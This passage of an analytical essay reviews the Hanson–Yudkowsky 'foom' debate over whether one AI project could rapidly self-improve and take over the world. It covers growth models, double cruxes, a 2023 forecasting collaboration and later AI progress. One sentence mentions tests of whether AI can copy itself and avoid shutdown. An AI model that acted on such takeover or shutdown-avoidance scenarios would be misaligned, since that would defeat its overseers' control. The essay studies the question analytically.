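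### More workers or faster ones

Yudkowsky also complained that the paper never mentions minds that think faster than humans. Hanson answered that the simplest standard models combine the number of workers, their hours, their thinking speed and their training into a single quantity of labour. A model that tracks only thinking speed has to hold the other factors constant. He later added that real research labs, such as Intel's, trade their workers' hours against pay and experience, so they care about much more than speed.

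Yudkowsky objected that nine women can't have a baby in one month. He then offered an argument that doesn't depend on knowing exactly how speed and numbers compare. If chips become a hundred times faster, you can run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many researchers, or do some mixture of the two. You will choose whatever brings the most progress, so the effect must be at least as strong as speeding up research a hundredfold. Hanson allowed that it would be reasonable to build a model in which speed counts differently in the research sector.

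That was a real concession, but Yudkowsky's argument works only if everything else that research needs speeds up too. In Hanson's equation, a hundred times as much labour multiplies output by 100^0.25, or about 3.2, until the economy builds more factories and other capital. Yudkowsky got a much larger effect by assuming faster robots and sensors from the start. Much of the difference between the models comes from this assumption, and neither man had evidence about how quickly an economy of uploads could speed up its laboratories and factories.

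Hanson was also unimpressed by the mere existence of feedback loops. In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", on 4 December, he listed several familiar examples. A larger population contains more people to invent things, cheaper transport lets firms serve larger regions more cheaply, and cheaper information storage lets businesses study more of what they do. Dozens of such factors interact, and together they usually produce plain exponential growth, with a rare jump to a faster rate. Hanson said that if you model two factors that speed each other up and leave out everything else, including diminishing returns, you can easily get growth to infinity. A real foom would need a loop much stronger than all the effects that dampen it.

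This is a better objection to Moore's Researchers than the lack of vetting, because it identifies what is missing from the model. Yudkowsky could answer part of it. He had argued that Intel's present loop was weak because better computers would barely help the company, and that the uploads' loop would be strong because chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. But he had not estimated the dampening effects.

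### Looking for a referee

Yudkowsky asked Hanson what criterion a model must meet to count as vetted, and how many new assumptions can be added to a standard equation before it becomes a new abstraction. He thought Hanson's model would at best tie with his own if people ignored the conclusions and the academic presentation and asked only how far past experience supported the mathematics. He suspected that Hanson was demanding more evidence because he had other objections to Yudkowsky's premises and conclusions, though Yudkowsky allowed that those objections might be valid.

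Hanson told another commenter that there was no sharp line and no rule against ever using unvetted ideas. He said that vetting is a matter of degree, as is the distance between where people tested an idea and where you want to use it, and he wanted people's confidence to reflect both. He told Yudkowsky that most of the blog's readers couldn't judge which model looked better vetted, and that the thousands of specialists who had spent decades developing ways to judge growth models were in the best position to do so. He added that he had given more detailed reasons for finding Yudkowsky's model unsatisfactory.

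Yudkowsky said that he had no problem with the detailed reasons. He found the appeal to vetting hard to answer unless he could ask members of the profession which parts they considered vetted, and on what evidence. Even then he might not trust them, since they had only studied human economies. He was right that expertise may not carry over. But nobody had studied any other kind of economy, so if that is a reason not to trust growth economists, it is hard to say who could be trusted.

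They tried to find a judge. Yudkowsky suggested the economist James Miller. Hanson doubted that Miller had done much research on growth and proposed his colleague Garett Jones, who specialised in intelligence and growth. (Econlib (2010) later reported that Jones was writing a book on why a nation's IQ matters more than one's own.) Yudkowsky was interested but asked whether Hanson had already discussed the issue with Jones. He said he wouldn't cite the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman in support of his views, because the two of them had talked too much for Cheeseman to be an unbiased referee.

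Hanson answered that Jones had seen his growth paper and liked it, but that they had never discussed Yudkowsky's concepts. He had once sent Jones a link to Yudkowsky's post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), and he offered to forward Jones's reply. Yudkowsky then wrote that the "email reply looks fine". That reply was about the post, in which Yudkowsky asked whether economists' methods could help measure intelligence, and not about the two growth models. The published exchange contains no judgement from Jones on the models, and he would not have been an ideal referee because he already liked Hanson's paper.

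Growth economists later took up the subject. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) considered whether AI might lead to a "singularity", and Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, surveyed models with both learning by doing and automated research. So economists, whose judgement Hanson wanted, have treated runaway growth as a question they can study with their methods.

### How far the check succeeds

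Yudkowsky's check works well against a strict rule that rejects every model nobody has tested in the conditions it describes, since that rule would reject Hanson's model along with Moore's Researchers. But Hanson said he held no such rule, and his model has more support than Moore's Researchers. Economists had used most of Hanson's equations on real economies, while nobody had tested whether chip progress follows the time that researchers experience. This gives Hanson a fair reason to trust his equations more, but not much reason to expect steady growth after machines replace workers, since they also allow growth to accelerate.

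We can infer less about Hanson's motives from the check. Moore's Researchers models a whole civilisation speeding up together, with no single project pulling ahead. Hanson could have accepted all of it and still put the chance of a sudden local takeover below 1%. Vetting the model also would not have tested the claims about redesigned minds that Yudkowsky called the core of his argument, because he had left redesign out of the model.

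Hanson restated his position in February 2013, in "Foom Debate, Again". Yudkowsky had complained the year before that people played "reference class tennis", each insisting on a favourite comparison, and that Hanson's "one true analogy" was to the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson denied believing in one true analogy and said the arrivals of humans, farming and industry gave only a weak starting estimate. He argued that many dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but overall growth had risen suddenly and lastingly only three times. He granted that AIs' ability to redesign minds would be a new factor, but thought it unlikely to produce a foom unless economists' existing categories gave some special reason to expect one.

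This version is easier to argue with than the complaint about vetting. Yudkowsky could reply that a change to the thinker isn't just one more factor, or that Hanson's count depends on what we call a factor. The count also isn't enough to establish Hanson's conclusion. If three out of, say, sixty factors produced jumps, that would be 5% of them, so he still needed his separate reasons for thinking that a jump would be shared.

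Hanson accepted that a new problem may need some new concepts, but he thought that "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth", ideas from economics should mostly shape how we think about AI, and not the reverse. This approach makes sense if the growth takes years and people can revise their ideas as they watch. If it took weeks, as Yudkowsky thought it might, the evidence Hanson was waiting for would come too late to be much use.

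## Did the post find the point on which the disagreement turned?

Yudkowsky guessed that the disagreement came from Hanson's human-like black boxes. Hanson had given a different answer the day before, in "Wrapping Up". He wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", and suspected that it all came down to how powerful architecture is in AI and how quickly people can find insights about it.

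Hanson imagined a series of twenty deep insights, each making a system twice as effective, which is just enough for the project to find the next one. Twenty doublings multiply the system's power by about a million. Hanson thought this was nowhere near enough to take over the world, so anyone who expected a local takeoff had to believe in many more insights, or much stronger ones. In AI research he had seen only "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts", often in systems with too little content. He asked what evidence there was for a dense sequence of powerful insights, and whether natural selection had ever found such a sequence.

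The number of insights needed depends on what you measure. Hanson thought a takeover needed twenty orders of magnitude, or about 66 doublings. Yudkowsky put two to six orders of magnitude between the critical point and nanotechnology, or only about 7 to 20 doublings. At one doubling each, Hanson's twenty insights would cover Yudkowsky's range up to that stage. The two men could have agreed that exactly twenty such insights remained to be found and still disagreed about foom.

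Hanson's question is nearly the same as the one Yudkowsky asked himself on his walk that day, about how much of AI reduces to large insights. Yudkowsky could have replied directly to Hanson by reporting his answer in the post, but he wrote about black boxes instead.

On 11 December, in "What I Think, If Not Why", Yudkowsky answered that most of intelligence comes down to deep insights about architecture. His example was Bayes nets, diagrams that represent which things influence which and with what probabilities. A mind that knows to look for this kind of structure can apply that knowledge to almost any subject. But he added that he had not yet addressed the point much on the blog, so after a month of argument he had barely defended the claim that bore most directly on Hanson's question. He asked readers to recall how lawful intelligence had seemed to them before they read the blog, compare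 that with how it seemed now, and extrapolate. A reader who did this might expect more insights to come, but would have no idea how many or how strong.

### A portrait Yudkowsky did not recognise

Hanson also followed Yudkowsky's suggestion to look deeper. In "Two Visions Of Heritage", on 9 December, he contrasted two pictures of what the future inherits from the past. In his own, this heritage is a huge stock of innovations in cells, minds and the habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. Competition steadily adds to the stock, mostly with modular content, and people's beliefs and values change as it grows. In the picture he attributed to Yudkowsky, a small team of geniuses, probably alive in 2008, builds an AI that reinvents nearly everything from scratch and forever loves what the team told it to love.

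Yudkowsky replied that this didn't represent his views "even poorly". He then asked what good Hanson's own picture contained that would come about even if almost nobody in the future valued it. Hanson said he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. As an example of a change in values, he suggested that ems might be only mildly upset at death when many recent copies of them lived on, which didn't seem terrible to him.

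Hanson was plainly less troubled than Yudkowsky by the thought of values drifting, but changing his mind about that would not have given either man a new reason to think foom more or less likely. On 15 December Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. Hanson said he would think very carefully and take advice. He also approved of Yudkowsky working on plans for such power, and objected only that people who overestimated the chance of needing them would neglect other important scenarios. That objection depends on how likely a local takeoff is.

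### What a double crux would have to do

A later method gives a stricter test of whether two people have found the point that divides them. Sabien (2017), in *Double Crux*, described an exercise from the workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills. You believe some statement A and your partner rejects it. Together you look for another statement B, such that:

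- you believe B and your partner does not;
- if you learned that B was false, you would give up A;
- if your partner learned that B was true, they would accept A.

In Sabien's example, A is the claim that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. Ideally B is more concrete than A and easier to check. If it isn't, the pair can look for a C beneath it, and then a D, until they reach something they can research or test. Sabien counts finding B as progress even before anyone settles it, because both people now agree on what would settle A.

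Sabien's *Double Crux*, the handbook version, lists Aumann's theorem, which Yudkowsky and Hanson also had in mind, among the concepts underlying the technique. But Yudkowsky was looking for the cause of a belief, while Sabien was looking for a statement whose truth or falsehood would change the belief. The cause may not be such a statement. For example, an economist's training may cause her to doubt foom, but her training isn't a claim that someone could disprove to change her mind.

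Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about a probability, so their crux would have to move a number. Suppose, with invented figures, that each would give foom a 50% chance if B were true and 0.1% if it were false. Someone who puts foom at 1% must then think B about 1.8% likely:

0.018 × 50% + 0.982 × 0.1% ≈ 1%

Someone who puts foom at 10% must think B is about 20% likely. B would then account for the whole disagreement.

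### Three candidates

The black box fails this test for Hanson. He could accept that AIs will run faster than brains and rewrite their own code, and still expect no project to get far ahead. In "Debating Yudkowsky", a 2011 summary of his position, he said that these advantages did not count as the relevant kind of insight because every competing AI team would have them. Yudkowsky, however, would lose what he called the core of his argument if redesigned minds turned out to be hardly better than ours. AI developers can also observe what happens when they enlarge or redesign a system. So Yudkowsky had found a point that mattered a great deal to his own view, but he had not shown that it mattered to Hanson's.

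The contrast between architecture and content comes closer to the point on which the disagreement turned. Both men described nearly that point when they debated in person in June 2011, at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and in Hanson's account afterwards. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Hanson, who opposed it, wrote after the debate that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Yudkowsky said in his closing remarks that the case against him depended on intelligence being divided into very small pieces that people develop in many different places.

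Yudkowsky and Hanson offered different evidence on this point. Yudkowsky pointed out that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and that the brain seems to have a few major systems working together, much as we have one heart instead of a hundred small ones. Hanson answered that the correlation could come from able people marrying each other, or from something in brain chemistry that affects every task. He thought humans had outdone chimpanzees because language let us build up a culture, which brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. He also cited research attributing most of innovation's value to many small improvements. Before the debate, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40. Afterwards, they favoured Hanson by 33 to 32, and twenty fewer people had an opinion. Hanson told them they should be undecided.

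Hanson said that evidence of many powerful insights would change his view considerably, provided that rivals could not quickly copy them. Learning that deep insights are rare would weaken Yudkowsky's case, but he would still have other arguments. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* he gave three short versions of his case: computers doing the research that improves computers, the steep rise in ability from chimpanzees to humans, and an AI suddenly getting a thousand times more hardware. He said you could imagine a hard takeoff happening because of just one of these. Even if deep insights are rare, for example, an AI might still pull ahead by getting much more hardware. Sabien allows for this situation, in which someone has eight "co-cruxes" and any five are enough.

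Nobody can count insights that people haven't had yet, so this candidate has to be tested through a more observable question. A good one would be how much a single discovery improves the discoverer's system and how long rivals take to catch up. Either Hanson or Yudkowsky could have bet on the answer, but they never agreed on such a question.

Of the three possible cruxes, the dispute over unvetted abstractions is the weakest. Hanson would still have thought that Yudkowsky's growth model left out the effects that dampen growth, even if he had dropped his demand for vetting. If Yudkowsky had accepted the demand, he would have lost an argument for foom and would have had to become less confident, but he would have gained no argument against it, and he expected such a rule to leave out the most important factor in the future. No experiment on AI can settle how far to trust untested concepts,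 though people could compare the forecasting records of those who rely on them and those who don't. Different attitudes to such concepts may still be a *cause* of the disagreement, and later research gives some reason to think so.

### When 22 people looked for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) summarises a larger attempt, reported in full in "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". In April and May 2023 the Institute brought together eleven people who were very worried about AI and eleven who were not. The sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts on AI risk. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. For eight weeks the two groups read, made forecasts and talked online. The median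 sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

The participants were forecasting the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Some of this small convergence came from events outside the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

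The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

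A good crux may do so little because the surprising answer is usually the unlikely one. The researchers give an example of a concerned person who starts at 25% and thinks some reassuring event has a one in five chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls all the way to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

So a question can matter a great deal to someone and still probably not change their view much. The researchers also note that if one question could remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

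Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well, because the groups could summarise each other's arguments. They did this better than Hanson, whose account of Yudkowsky's position Yudkowsky had rejected outright. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

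The deeper differences that the Forecasting Research Institute reported resemble the 2008 dispute over vetted abstractions and historical comparisons much more than the one over architecture. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. But the Institute studied a small group of people chosen because they disagreed, so we can't assume that the same differences divide AI researchers in general.

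On other subjects, researchers who collaborate with an opponent don't reliably change their minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to locate disagreements without bringing anyone together. They used several language models to break down arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises, then compared pairs of speakers who reached opposite conclusions. They called a difference a "root" if it would remain after the pair had settled their other differences. On existential risk, about 40% of the roots were claims about what causes what, and 26% were forecasts. Claims about present facts were 39% of the premises but only 19% of the roots.

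One pair studied by Koçak and colleagues nearly repeats the foom debate. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that new discoveries will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves. Koçak and colleagues traced four of the pair's other differences to whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The method has an obvious weakness, since speakers left at least one premise unstated in 76% of the arguments and the language models had to supply it. Speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated, but only 9% of their factual ones. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that a lasting disagreement rests on something hard to expose, though a speaker may also leave out a premise because it seems obvious.

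### What AI has shown since

The two men took up the question again in October 2017, after Google's DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. This program learned Go only by playing against itself, and within days it became stronger than the versions that had beaten the best human players. Yudkowsky saw it as evidence that a fairly simple architecture could quickly overtake what people had spent centuries learning. Hanson replied that simple, general tools had long done better than humans at particular tasks, and that Go was another. He argued that AlphaGo Zero didn't show that one simple design could handle the enormous range of tasks an economy needs.

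The language models that came next learned from vast amounts of human writing, which is closer to Hanson's view that a successful AI inherits a huge stock of content from people. He had also argued in 2011 that most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let researchers use old methods more vigorously. Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to need much less data than a human does, although he allowed for "a huge pool of e-data" at a later stage. But developers used general learning methods that work on nearly any text, rather than typing in facts one by one as the builders of Cyc did. This supports Yudkowsky's view that intelligence is about being able to learn.

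Hanson's forecast on locality has held up better so far. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the front of the field, and the best openly available models are only some months behind. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) recalls the scenario that people associated with Yudkowsky a decade or two earlier, in which a small team's system quickly reaches superintelligence using very little computing power. The leading systems have instead come from large companies using enormous amounts of it. But Yudkowsky expected rapid self-improvement to begin only after AI reached a critical point, so a close race before then is only modest evidence against him.

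In 2021 Yudkowsky conceded one error, saying that during the 2010s deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had advanced much faster and become general much earlier than the picture he had argued to Hanson suggested. He also distinguished the claim that AI may improve a great deal when people simply make it bigger from the claim that a capable enough AI will be able to improve itself to superintelligence. He was far surer of the second claim, and thought the threshold was not very far above human ability and might be below it. Human researchers produced the progress of the 2010s, so it bears mostly on the first claim.

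Yudkowsky's general view has changed less. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the first two thirds of the book as roughly the story that he and others told between 2005 and 2008, including foom. Some readers think the book's argument works without foom. Others reply that only a sudden, local takeoff would leave humanity with a single chance to get the AI's values right.

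Hanson has also kept to his view. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected a transition of about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, after which the world economy might double every few months or faster. In 2008 he had spoken of the next century and a transition of several years, so if anything he had moved further from Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky's argument about redesigned minds is mainly about what happens once AI does the research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that we might soon be able to build an AI smart enough to develop its own successor.

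If such a system improved AI much faster than human researchers do, Hanson would find it harder to defend his view that powerful insights into architecture are rare. It would be weaker evidence on whether one project would pull ahead, because rival companies could also use their models for research. To learn that, we would need to see whether a developer whose models are slightly better at research increases its lead, or its rivals keep catching up within months.
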